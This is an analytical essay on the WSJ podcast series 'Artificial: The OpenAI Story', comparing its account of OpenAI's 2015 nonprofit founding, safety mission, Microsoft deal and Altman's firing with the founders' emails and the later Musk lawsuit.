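# "Artificial: The OpenAI Story" on OpenAI's 2015 founding and its safety mission

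## The series and its account of OpenAI's founding

*Artificial: The OpenAI Story* is a four-part podcast series about OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It ran from 3 December 2023 to 14 January 2024 on The Journal, a weekday news podcast that the Wall Street Journal and Spotify co-produce. Kate Linebaugh, then one of the show's hosts, narrates it. She tells how Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and how it came to need billions of dollars. She also recounts how its board fired Altman, by then chief executive, in November 2023, and how he returned within days.

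The producers advertise The Wall Street Journal's *The Journal* as a source of stories about "money, business and power", and the series keeps to those subjects. Linebaugh came to the series as a business journalist. When the paper made her a co-host, she had worked there for 14 years and had covered General Electric and Toyota's recall over sudden acceleration, according to Talking Biz News. Roush (2025), in *WSJ taps new editors for business, finance and economics coverage*, reported her later appointment as corporate editor. About half of episode 2 explains how OpenAI's language models improved, but money and corporate control drive the plot.

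Episode 1, "The Dream", covers OpenAI's founding. Episode 2, "Selling Out", came out later in December and covers 2017 to the end of 2020. Episode 3, on ChatGPT, came out in January, and episode 4, "Behind Sam Altman's Firing", ended the series. This account relies on machine-made transcripts of episode 2, from Podchaser, and episode 4, from a transcription blog. Both transcripts garble names, which appear here in their usual spelling. The Wall Street Journal's page for episode 1 was not accessible, so everything about that episode comes from its published description and from what Linebaugh recalls of the founding in episodes 2 and 4.

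Linebaugh defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "a machine as smart or smarter than a human". The trailer describes it more practically as an AI that could do most jobs better than a human. That is closer to OpenAI's own definition, which VentureBeat gave in 2019 as a highly autonomous system able to outperform humans at most tasks. AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that escape human control. OpenAI (2019) described its safety work as making sure that systems are "aligned with human values". Its concerns at the time included machines pursuing goals that their operators had specified badly, and malicious people subverting systems already in use.

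The trailer, The Wall Street Journal's *Introducing* (2023), came out on 29 November, twelve days after Altman's firing. Its description gives the thesis of the series, that OpenAI began as "an idealistic nonprofit" and its leaders "would compromise nearly every one of their founding ideals" to make it one of the world's top AI laboratories. The series ends with the firing, but the reporting had begun by September, when Linebaugh's team interviewed one of the main witnesses.

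### The founding

In the published description of episode 1 of The Wall Street Journal's *Artificial*, a group of "Silicon Valley heavy-hitters" meet for dinner in 2015. They believe the time has come to build a super-intelligent AI, and they found a nonprofit laboratory to try. The description conveys their ambition and idealism but does not mention danger. That is weak evidence of what the episode itself contains, but it means the safety half of the founding story has to come from the later recaps.

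The fullest recap is in episode 2, where Linebaugh lists three principles to which she says OpenAI's leaders committed themselves in 2015:

- Openness: OpenAI would share its research.
- Safety: the goal was "safe AGI", and AGI alone would not do.
- Work for the good of the world instead of for shareholders.

For the third, she quotes the founders' wish to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Later in the episode, she describes the original OpenAI as "the nonprofit alternative to big tech".

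The quotation is accurate and comes from the announcement of 11 December 2015, in which OpenAI (2015) also set out its aim to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". That aim clearly supports the third principle. The announcement supports openness almost as clearly, though its wording is slightly softer than Linebaugh's. OpenAI said it would "strongly" encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

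Safety is the item on Linebaugh's list that fits the announcement least well. The term AGI does not appear in the announcement. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed it, wrote of "human-level AI" and of the damage it could do to society "if built or used incorrectly". They also wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", according to the copy Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*; the phrase on OpenAI's current page is only "as possible". "Safe AGI" is the language of OpenAI's 2019 post, and Linebaugh seems to have read it back into 2015. The worry behind the phrase was real in 2015, but a listener who takes her list for a founding text will think OpenAI promised something more definite in the announcement than it did.

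In Episode 4, Linebaugh says that OpenAI's founders were pursuing a dream of better medicine, better education and better lives for people everywhere, and that OpenAI was "also built on a fear" of the destruction that AI could cause. Another speaker in the episode traces the industry's odd features to that fear, including how AI companies structure themselves and how OpenAI composed its board. On this reading, the nonprofit form kept shareholders from claiming the benefits and put people with no financial interest in charge of a technology that the founders thought might be dangerous.

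### From Musk's exit to the Microsoft deal

Linebaugh says the first strain on OpenAI was a shortage of money. Its researchers had found that language models got better as they got bigger, and bigger models needed more computing power, but OpenAI was a nonprofit that depended on donations. When Musk left in 2018, she says, "he took his checkbook with him", and Altman had to find new money.

OpenAI's own posts complicate this account. At the time, OpenAI announced that Musk would leave the board but would "continue to donate and advise", and said the move would avoid a future conflict of interest with Tesla, his car company. But in a later post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI said he had withheld funding in late 2017, during an argument over who would control a planned for-profit company, and that Reid Hoffman had covered salaries in the meantime. If that is right, before Musk left, he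 had already stopped the money and some of the founders, including him, were already discussing a for-profit company. Those discussions matter more for the series than the funding does, because episode 2 presents the for-profit idea as Altman's answer to Musk's departure, with only a passing remark that it "had been kicking around for a while".

Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn, is the witness from September. He pledged $10 million at the start, and he recalls telling Altman after Musk's exit that he was happy to put in about $50 million. He also joined the nonprofit's board. Linebaugh explains that the board's job was to hold the company's leaders to their mission of building safe AGI for the good of humanity. Hoffman recalls that Altman asked him at a staff meeting what he would do if Altman were not doing his job well, for instance by not handling AI responsibly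 enough. Hoffman said he would help him. When Altman pressed, Hoffman said he would fire him. Altman replied that he wanted the staff to know Hoffman was holding him accountable.

This is the best scene in the episode because listeners in December 2023 knew that a board had just fired Altman. Hoffman did not know that when he told the story. He was also not in a position to keep the promise, because he had left the board earlier that year along with two other directors, as Fortune (2023) noted the day after the firing. Linebaugh does not mention his departure in episode 2.

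She calls even $50 million "a drop in the bucket". Altman considered government funding and a new cryptocurrency before settling on a for-profit arm that could take money from investors while the nonprofit board stayed in charge. In a clip from another podcast, he describes the aim as getting "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much". Linebaugh calls the idea controversial and recites the three founding principles at this point. She says the new structure let OpenAI court the investors its founders had wanted to do without.

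She leaves out the terms, which matter for judging how sharp the break was. Under the arrangement OpenAI announced in March 2019, first-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even at the expense of their returns. So the founders had tried to write the third principle into the contracts. It is less clear how much protection the cap gave, since a $10 million investment could still pay out $1 billion before the nonprofit received any surplus.

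Linebaugh gives OpenAI's reply to the thesis in one sentence, reporting that Altman declined to comment through the company and that OpenAI says its mission and guiding principles have not changed over time. She does not test that claim, but the company's posts allow a rough test. In March 2019 OpenAI wrote that it could do most good by developing new technology, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. In December 2020 OpenAI (2020) reported that it had launched "our first commercial product" that year, a paid service giving access to its models. The stated mission was the same in both posts, but the plan to postpone commerce until the mission was complete had lasted less than two years. This change supports Linebaugh's argument better than the existence of a for-profit arm does.

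Episode 2 then recounts how Altman ran into Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in a stairwell at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, in the summer of 2018 and pitched him OpenAI. The episode presents a neater order of events than the record supports. Linebaugh introduces the meeting with the words "With this new structure in place", but OpenAI did not announce the structure until March 2019. The talks with Microsoft may have helped to shape the for-profit arm, or the two may have proceeded in parallel.

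The agreement followed in July 2019. Microsoft would invest $1 billion and, Linebaugh says, get the sole right to license OpenAI's technology for future products, while OpenAI would get the computing power it needed. OpenAI (2019) also announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. Deepa Seetharaman, who covered OpenAI for the Journal, says that several executives, engineers and researchers feared Microsoft would sell products built on the technology before anyone had tested its safety enough. Ben Mann, a researcher, had prepared demonstrations of coding, creative writing, mathematics and translation to win Microsoft over. He says the deal "felt kind of scary" because a large company's incentives differ from a small one's.

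Linebaugh contrasts the deal with two of the founding principles, openness and safety, and says that the alternative to big tech was now "in bed with" one of its largest companies. Kahn (2019) had already used the same image in the headline of *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, two days after the announcement. The complaint that OpenAI had betrayed its founding therefore predates Altman's firing by more than four years.

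### The departures and the firing

Around the end of 2020, 11 employees left OpenAI, some of them senior researchers. Several, including Mann, went on to found a rival company, Anthropic. Linebaugh attributes the departures to the Microsoft deal, saying the change had been "all too much" for some of those who had worried about it. That is plausible, but the episode offers little evidence for it. The departures came almost a year and a half after the deal. Mann, who speaks as a founder of a competitor, is the only one of the 11 whom listeners hear, and although he describes his unease about Microsoft, he does not say in the episode that he left because of it.

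By early 2023 ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous and Microsoft had invested a further $10 billion. On 17 November that year, Sutskever and the three directors who did not work for the company, a majority of the six-member board, fired Altman over a video call. In a public statement, they accused him of being "not consistently candid" but gave no examples.

Episode 4 is largely an attempt to fill that gap. The Journal's reporters spoke to dozens of people and found several grievances that had built up. Helen Toner, one of the independent directors, had co-written a paper that criticised the release of ChatGPT and praised Anthropic. Altman tried to get the other directors to remove her and, in doing so, misrepresented what one of them had told him. Sutskever brought the board a list of about 20 incidents in which, he said, Altman had misled executives. A group of senior executives separately complained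 to the board that Altman was pitting people against each other.

Hoffman had promised to punish a chief executive who did not treat AI responsibly enough, but the board complained of one who did not tell it the truth. Musk guesses in a clip that OpenAI's researchers had discovered something dangerous, but the reporters found nothing to support him. The firing is still linked to the founding, because the board had been the main safeguard of OpenAI's founding principles since 2019. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* quotes a follow-up statement in which the directors wrote that Altman's behaviour had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Directors who could not trust what the chief executive told them could not safeguard the founding principles, whether or not he had made any particular decision badly. Linebaugh reminds listeners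 that the board answered to humanity and not to investors, but she does not use the directors' statement, which would have tied the firing to her thesis more closely than anything in the episode.

The argument depends more on Altman's return. By the company's count, more than 95% of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Keach Hagey, another Journal reporter, says the staff were loyal because Altman inspired them, they enjoyed the work, and the firing had put on hold a deal in which they were about to sell shares at a company valuation of almost $90 billion. Four days after the firing, OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back. Toner and one other independent director resigned, and Microsoft gained a non-voting seat on the board.

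One of the reporters concludes that once enormous sums are at stake, "no governance structure or highfalutin principles" will stop people with money from getting what they want. Hagey's own list suggests a mix of causes, and she also faults the directors for explaining themselves so poorly. Linebaugh is harsher, saying that "OpenAI is the big tech of AI." She says it now sells products, runs an app store and hopes for billions in revenue, and has come close to being the kind of company it was trying not to be.

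The Wall Street Journal's *The Journal* later took the same view. When OpenAI decided to become a for-profit corporation, an episode described a "permanent change" in the company's ethos and referred listeners back to the series.

### Who speaks and who declined

Linebaugh draws on former employees, investors and reporters. The former employees are Mann, and Melanie Subbiah, who worked on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI built after the Microsoft talks began. Both joined after the company published GPT-2 in 2019, so neither has first-hand knowledge of the founding. The investors are Hoffman and Vinod Khosla, who put in $50 million and called the directors who fired Altman "a kooky board that was doing kooky things". Seetharaman, Hagey and their colleague Berber Jin report what unnamed sources told them.

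The fourth is Toner, whose interview The Wall Street Journal advertised as an exclusive. Asked whether the board had feared that OpenAI was on the verge of AGI, she answers "Pass". She also declines to discuss her paper or Altman's relations with the board, citing in part an internal investigation then under way. She spoke more freely in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out, when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. Her account supports the reporters' version of the episode with the paper, though she was a party to the dispute.

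Microsoft declined to comment for episode 2, and OpenAI declined to make Altman available for episode 4. Sutskever did not respond, but his lawyer said that some accounts of his actions were inaccurate, without saying which. In these two episodes, all four founders appear only in recordings made for other audiences, such as conference talks and other people's podcasts, so Linebaugh could not challenge any of them there with the claim that they had abandoned their 2015 goals.

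## Why the founders said they started OpenAI

The founders explained their reasons more fully to one another than to the public. Many of their planning emails were released only after the series had ended, through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's published replies, so Linebaugh could not have used them. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles them online in date order. The emails mostly support the reasons the founders gave publicly, but they also contain reservations about openness that the founders kept out of the announcement.

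### The announcement of December 2015

OpenAI's stated goal was to "advance digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". That sentence ends with the phrase about financial return that Linebaugh quotes. Brockman and Sutskever said that researchers who didn't have to make a profit could concentrate on doing good. They expected AI to eventually match people at almost any intellectual task, but thought it was hard to predict when. When that came within reach, they wanted there to be a leading laboratory that would put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

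Brockman and Sutskever wrote about benefiting everyone throughout the text and made specific commitments to openness. They gave danger half a sentence, the remark about the damage AI could do, and announced no research on safety. The only other sign of caution was the word "safely", which OpenAI later dropped. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) still included the word on 12 December. Five days later, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the passage without it in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Unless he misquoted it, OpenAI cut the word within a week.

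The drafts help explain the balance. On 8 December Musk sent Altman an opening that warned against letting the power of AI become "overly concentrated", and Altman kept the idea in his revision. Neither draft mentioned safety. Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and Brockman had written two weeks earlier that the message mainly had to appeal to researchers. Few of the people they hoped to hire seem to have been preoccupied with superintelligence. The writer for MIT Technology Review, who had spent that week at the field's biggest conference, found some interest in long-term risks but thought most of the technical work gave little reason to fear for humanity. A recruiting message for that audience is poor evidence of how worried the founders were. In June Altman had told Musk privately that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

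OpenAI put safety at the front of its stated mission after the announcement but before its 2019 post. An undated mission page from when OpenAI had 60 staff describes the mission as "to build safe AGI" and to spread the benefits. Sutskever counted 55 staff in July 2017, so the page probably dates from around then. Linebaugh's wording for the safety principle fits OpenAI at that time better than at its announcement.

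### The fear of Google and DeepMind

Altman made the basic case to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015. He had been considering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that Y Combinator (YC), the firm he then ran, which funds and advises new companies, start a "Manhattan Project for AI".

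Google was the obvious company to worry about because it had been buying AI research groups. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history drawing on interviews with more than 80 people, describes two of these purchases. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two graduate students trained a neural network to recognise everyday objects with surprising accuracy. They auctioned themselves to the big technology companies, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. It later paid $650 million for DeepMind, the London laboratory that Demis Hassabis and two colleagues had set up to build AGI.

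In 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That is an exaggeration, since Facebook was also hiring heavily. But Altman, on the other side of the case, similarly testified that he almost did not start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead that trying looked hopeless (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

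Of Google's advantages, the founders worried most about talent. Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that nobody could yet build human-level AI because the key ideas were missing. Top people produced such ideas, he wrote, and large clusters of computers were helpful but less important. If he was right, a new laboratory had a chance, because it could never outspend Google on machines but might persuade a few dozen researchers to move. (By the summer of 2017 he had come to put far more weight on computing power.)

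Persuading researchers to join was expensive. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year. Brockman reported that Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million. On the morning of the announcement, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone and was "literally cornering people" at the conference. OpenAI raised the team's salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch.

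One reason Musk feared Google's lead was that whoever built the first very capable AI might end up with power that nobody could check. He wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given "their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

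The emails contain no evidence that DeepMind held any such philosophy, and the history by Metz and colleagues suggests DeepMind's founders were at least as cautious as OpenAI's. They sold to Google on condition that nobody used their technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversaw any AGI. Facebook had offered them more money but refused the conditions. Musk knew about the ethics board, which held its first meeting at his rocket company, SpaceX, on 14 August 2015. He had more reason to worry about who owned DeepMind. He had invested early after Hassabis told him over lunch that superintelligent machines might follow humanity to Mars, and the sale to Google ended whatever influence he had.

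Musk also distrusted Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, who had been his friend for more than a decade. The two argued at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, and Musk later described the insult as "the last straw". They stopped speaking soon afterwards.

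According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the party guests, report nothing so blunt. If Musk's account is even roughly right, his fear was reasonable, because the person with the best chance of controlling the first superhuman AI did not think human survival was the thing to protect.

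Musk then told the court that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'". That is hard to accept if he meant the quarrel at the party, because he had already agreed to the project by then. Altman had suggested the laboratory in May and sent a detailed plan on 24 June, and Musk answered "Agree on all" that night. The quarrel may have strengthened his resolve. Musk was also a plaintiff trying to show that OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims. Still, the wish to balance Google appears in the 2015 emails, and he has stuck to it since. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's grip on AI, and that the effort may have done the opposite, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge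 Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

### The Rosewood dinner

A few weeks after the party, Musk dined with Altman and several researchers at the Rosewood, a hotel in Silicon Valley. This is presumably the dinner in the description of episode 1. According to an account quoted in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023), the guests discussed whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or with many independent ones, and concluded that many systems would check and balance each other.

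Altman has since played the evening down. In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he agreed that it was "very much a dinner about AI" but said that this one moment "gets mythologized forever". He said there were many dinners that summer, including many with Musk, and that this one is remembered because a lot of people were there.

The emails support him. Before the dinner, Altman and Musk had agreed on a first team of seven to ten people, and Altman had picked out a spare building in Mountain View for them. So the two men arrived with plans already made, and the dinner was probably meant in part to win over the researchers. That work continued for months. Brockman, who had been the first engineer at the payments company Stripe, left it that year to help start OpenAI. The group also held an offsite in Napa, where it drew up a three-step technical plan, according to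 the notes to a later podcast interview, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*.

### What the nonprofit was for

The founders proposed to develop the technology before anyone else and then give it away. This plan depended on something stopping them from keeping it, which the nonprofit form was supposed to do. In his first email, Altman suggested a structure in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". His June plan gave ownership of the technology to a foundation, which would use it "for the good of the world". Where it was unclear what that required, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

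He also wanted to give the researchers a salary and a stake in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their chance of getting rich would be "uncorrelated to what they build". A researcher who earns nothing extra from releasing a system has less reason to rush the release or overlook a danger in it. Musk accepted this in June, but by November he thought combining Y Combinator stock with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives".

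The legal papers made part of the plan binding. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the certificate of incorporation of 8 December 2015. Under the certificate, OpenAI may not exist for anyone's private gain. Its assets are permanently dedicated to its charitable purpose and must pass to another charity or to government if OpenAI closes. It must also "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which leaves much to judgement. The certificate does not mention safety. OpenAI went further in its 2016 application for tax exemption, saying that it did not plan to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

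Altman gave a more modest reason in the Stratechery interview. He said OpenAI was a nonprofit because its founders thought it would be a research lab with no product or business model. That fits the tax application, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because in 2015 he had already described the nonprofit as the way to make the technology belong to the world.

Altman proposed the most specific safeguard anyone put forward in an email to Musk on 20 November 2015, three weeks before the announcement. The bylaws of the laboratory, then called YC AI, would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The laboratory would be a Delaware nonprofit, and Musk, Altman and Sutskever would sit on its board and elect two outsiders.

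Unlike a general promise to be careful, this rule would have given the decision to the board instead of the people who had built the system and might be eager to show it off. The founders would still have held the majority, with two outsiders among five directors. The rule had gaps, since it depended on somebody recognising that a technology was dangerous, and it covered only releasing a system, not building it.

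Musk ignored the clause in his reply, which OpenAI (2024) published along with Altman's email. He objected to the tie to Y Combinator and suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company alongside a charity. The dispute over the founders' motives is partly about how far this reply undercuts his later complaints.

OpenAI did not put the clause in its bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016. The copy it filed in 2017 contains no rule about consent before release. The board had general authority over OpenAI, so it could have blocked a release it knew about, but the bylaws did not require anyone to ask it first. The filing does not show whether the employment contracts mentioned the rule. The board also differed from the plan, which had included Sutskever. The directors on the 2017 form are Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark, OpenAI's president. Something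 close to Altman's idea appeared eight years later, while the series was still running. On 18 December 2023, a month after the firing, OpenAI said its board could hold back an AI model even if the company's leaders considered it safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023).

### The argument for many AIs

Altman and Musk made their fullest public case for OpenAI in a December 2015 interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy. Alexander's post and Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread* both quote long extracts from it. The steps of their argument, in order, are as follows.

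- AI will surpass human intelligence. Altman told Levy he expected OpenAI's own work to do so, and he had already told Musk that nobody could prevent it.
- The world will then have either many powerful AIs or very few. Musk called these "two schools of thought".
- An AI can be an extension of the person who uses it. Musk compared it to email and phone apps, which give people new powers without seeming like separate beings. What AIs do will then depend largely on what their users want.
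- Most people are good. Altman said that the "collective force of humanity" already contains the bad ones, and that many AIs would in the same way stop "the occasional bad actors".
- Nothing can contain a single AI that is vastly more powerful than everything else. If it malfunctions, or if someone malicious gets hold of it, "then we're really in a bad place".
- A company has shareholders to enrich and so has a reason to keep such an AI to itself. A nonprofit can make it available to everyone.

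The safest course, then, is to build advanced AI in a nonprofit and share it. This argument has three strengths. It does not require anyone to trust Google or OpenAI, because safety comes from the balance among many users rather than one owner's good character. It offers a single remedy for both malice and malfunction. It also gives people who fear AI a reason to build it, which Musk needed because, as Alexander pointed out, he had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

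The argument depends mainly on two of its steps, that the AIs stay under their users' control and that they are roughly equal in power. Brockman stated the second condition explicitly in March 2016, when he wrote in a draft answer for a Wired fact-checker that many agents with "about the same capabilities" could keep a bad actor in check. Publishing the research is not enough to make the AIs equal, because someone with far more computers could run the same code on a larger scale. Critics attacked both assumptions within a week of the launch.

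Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower a "Dr. Evil" who used its work. Musk called it an excellent question and said they had "debated quite a bit" about it. He also told Levy that OpenAI would be "very focused on safety", which is a firmer commitment than anything in the announcement.

### What each founder wanted

Musk's priority was to stop one company or person from controlling AI. In April 2016, when a New York Times reporter asked him about Mark Zuckerberg's dismissal of his fears, he wrote that AI's power had to be "widely distributed", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." He also pressed for speed and scale. He had Altman and Brockman announce a funding commitment of $1 billion instead of $100 million so that they would not sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

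Altman shared the worry about Google but was more openly excited about the technology itself. His June plan was to create "the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. In 2025, he said he had believed that building AGI and making it a force for good would be among the most exciting and positive things anyone could do. He had been looking for AGI projects for Y Combinator to fund, and OpenAI began as one of six YC research projects.

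Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He was the least committed of the four to any one theory of safety. In the Wired draft he called extending individual human wills the most promising path, but wrote that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers" and that OpenAI existed to look for them. He also wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, and that OpenAI might later withhold a dangerous technology.

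Sutskever's reasons in 2015 are the hardest to establish, because the released emails include nothing from him before January 2016. He signed the announcement and turned down a large offer from Google. That January, an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and Musk forwarded the message to the other three. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. Less than a month before this exchange, Altman had told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone.

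## Competing explanations of the founders' motives

In Linebaugh's account, the founders meant what they promised in 2015 but gradually compromised their ideals because they needed money. Musk, OpenAI and the company's critics each dispute some part of this account. Musk and OpenAI argued their versions before a federal jury in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. The best evidence for testing all these accounts is a set of emails from 2017 and early 2018, which became public because of the dispute between Musk and OpenAI.

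### Three rival accounts

Musk says he donated $38 million so that OpenAI would develop AI safely, as open source, for the benefit of humanity and not to make anyone rich. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026) reported his claim in court that Altman "stole a charity" by creating a for-profit company that became "the main thing". His lawyers argued that the nonprofit became a shell once its staff and intellectual property had moved to the for-profit arm, and that OpenAI abandoned open source and safety after its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. Musk's account is close to the thesis of the series, except that Linebaugh describes people giving way under pressure rather than stealing.

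OpenAI replies that its mission stayed the same and only the structure changed. In a December 2024 post, it wrote that a nonprofit had seemed the right path in 2015, but that its leaders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power to build AGI. It added that Musk had wanted a for-profit himself and left when he could not get a majority of the shares and full control. In court, the company's lawyers said he was suing to hurt a competitor of xAI, the AI company he had since launched.

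Critics of both sides think rivalry and the wish for control were there from the start. The Ringer (2026), whose reporter attended two weeks of the trial, found that "spite, petty rivalries, and subterfuge" routinely drove decisions at the top of the industry. Two books from 2025 also put power and personality near the centre of OpenAI's history. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* compares the big AI companies to colonial empires, and *The Optimist* is a biography of Altman by Keach Hagey, one of the Journal reporters heard in the series. If the critics are right, Linebaugh's story of founders who compromised their ideals is wrong, because the founders never held those ideals firmly.

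The accounts differ on whether safety motivated the founders or served as a justification, and on whether the nonprofit was essential to the mission or a means they could change.

### What AGI would cost

In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that AI research had changed. A large computer cluster used to let a laboratory run many experiments at once, but this was only a small advantage, so a university group could compete with Google. Now researchers could combine hundreds of processors to run a single experiment 100 times bigger than one machine could handle, in about the same time. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. A month later, in an email headed "The business of building AGI", he wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, but that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

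These emails support OpenAI's account of why its plans changed. A laboratory that mainly needs talent, as Sutskever thought OpenAI did in early 2016, could plausibly run on donations. Sutskever gave the same explanation as OpenAI under oath in 2026. The Ringer quotes him as saying that progress required "a big computer" and that paying for one was "the genesis of the for-profit conversations". This counts against the most cynical reading of the 2015 founding, in which the nonprofit was always a front for a company.

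The $10 billion figure does not show that only a for-profit could have paid, because it was a long-range forecast. For the coming year, Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. He thought they would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run, which was small next to the $1 billion OpenAI had announced at its launch. The urgency came from his timetable, which was far too fast. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. His $10 billion forecast, however, was too low, since Microsoft alone had put in $13 billion by 2023.

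Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that the people they were talking to had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. So a for-profit was the easier way to raise money, and perhaps the only way to keep up with Google. But keeping up with Google was a choice, and the emails contain no serious discussion of a slower laboratory that spent only what donors gave.

### Who would control a for-profit

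The founders were discussing OpenAI's structure by 13 July 2017. That day Brockman sent notes of a meeting with Musk to Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who acted as a go-between. Musk had said that a nonprofit was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed to Musk that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit in 2018 and at some point turn into a government project. In August, OpenAI's software beat the best human players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step.

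About six weeks of negotiation followed. Zilis reported that Musk was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60% of the company. On 13 September he proposed a board to which he would appoint four directors and "unequivocally have initial control of the company". OpenAI quotes those words as evidence that he demanded absolute control, but leaves out the end of his sentence, where he said this would "change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members, and at 16 he would have had a quarter of the influence, which he called his minimum. But new members needed the approval of all but one of the existing members. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board from growing, so his loss of control would have depended on his willingness to let it grow.

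Sutskever and Brockman saw the same problem. On 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts" and signed "Greg & Ilya", which told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want that, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis would create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

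They questioned Altman too, asking, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They could not understand why the chief executive's title mattered so much to him. They admitted that they had not objected to Musk's terms sooner because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions.

Musk ended the talks the same day. He told them to start something of their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would give no more money until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their start-up. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

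Musk's reply is the best support in these emails for his later claim that he was giving to a charity. But he wrote it after the others had turned down a for-profit that he would have controlled, and his wealth manager had registered a company for the purpose only five days earlier. OpenAI says he then proposed moving the laboratory into Tesla, which has shareholders. It also says that when it sent him the announcement of its for-profit arm in 2019, he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest. He may have believed that AGI would be safe in a company he ran and unsafe in one Altman ran, but that is a view about who should be in charge and does not require a nonprofit.

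Brockman seems to have taken the nonprofit more seriously than OpenAI's later account suggests. In January 2018 he told Musk that they must try their best "to remain a non-profit" because their duty should be to humanity. OpenAI announced the for-profit arm just over a year later.

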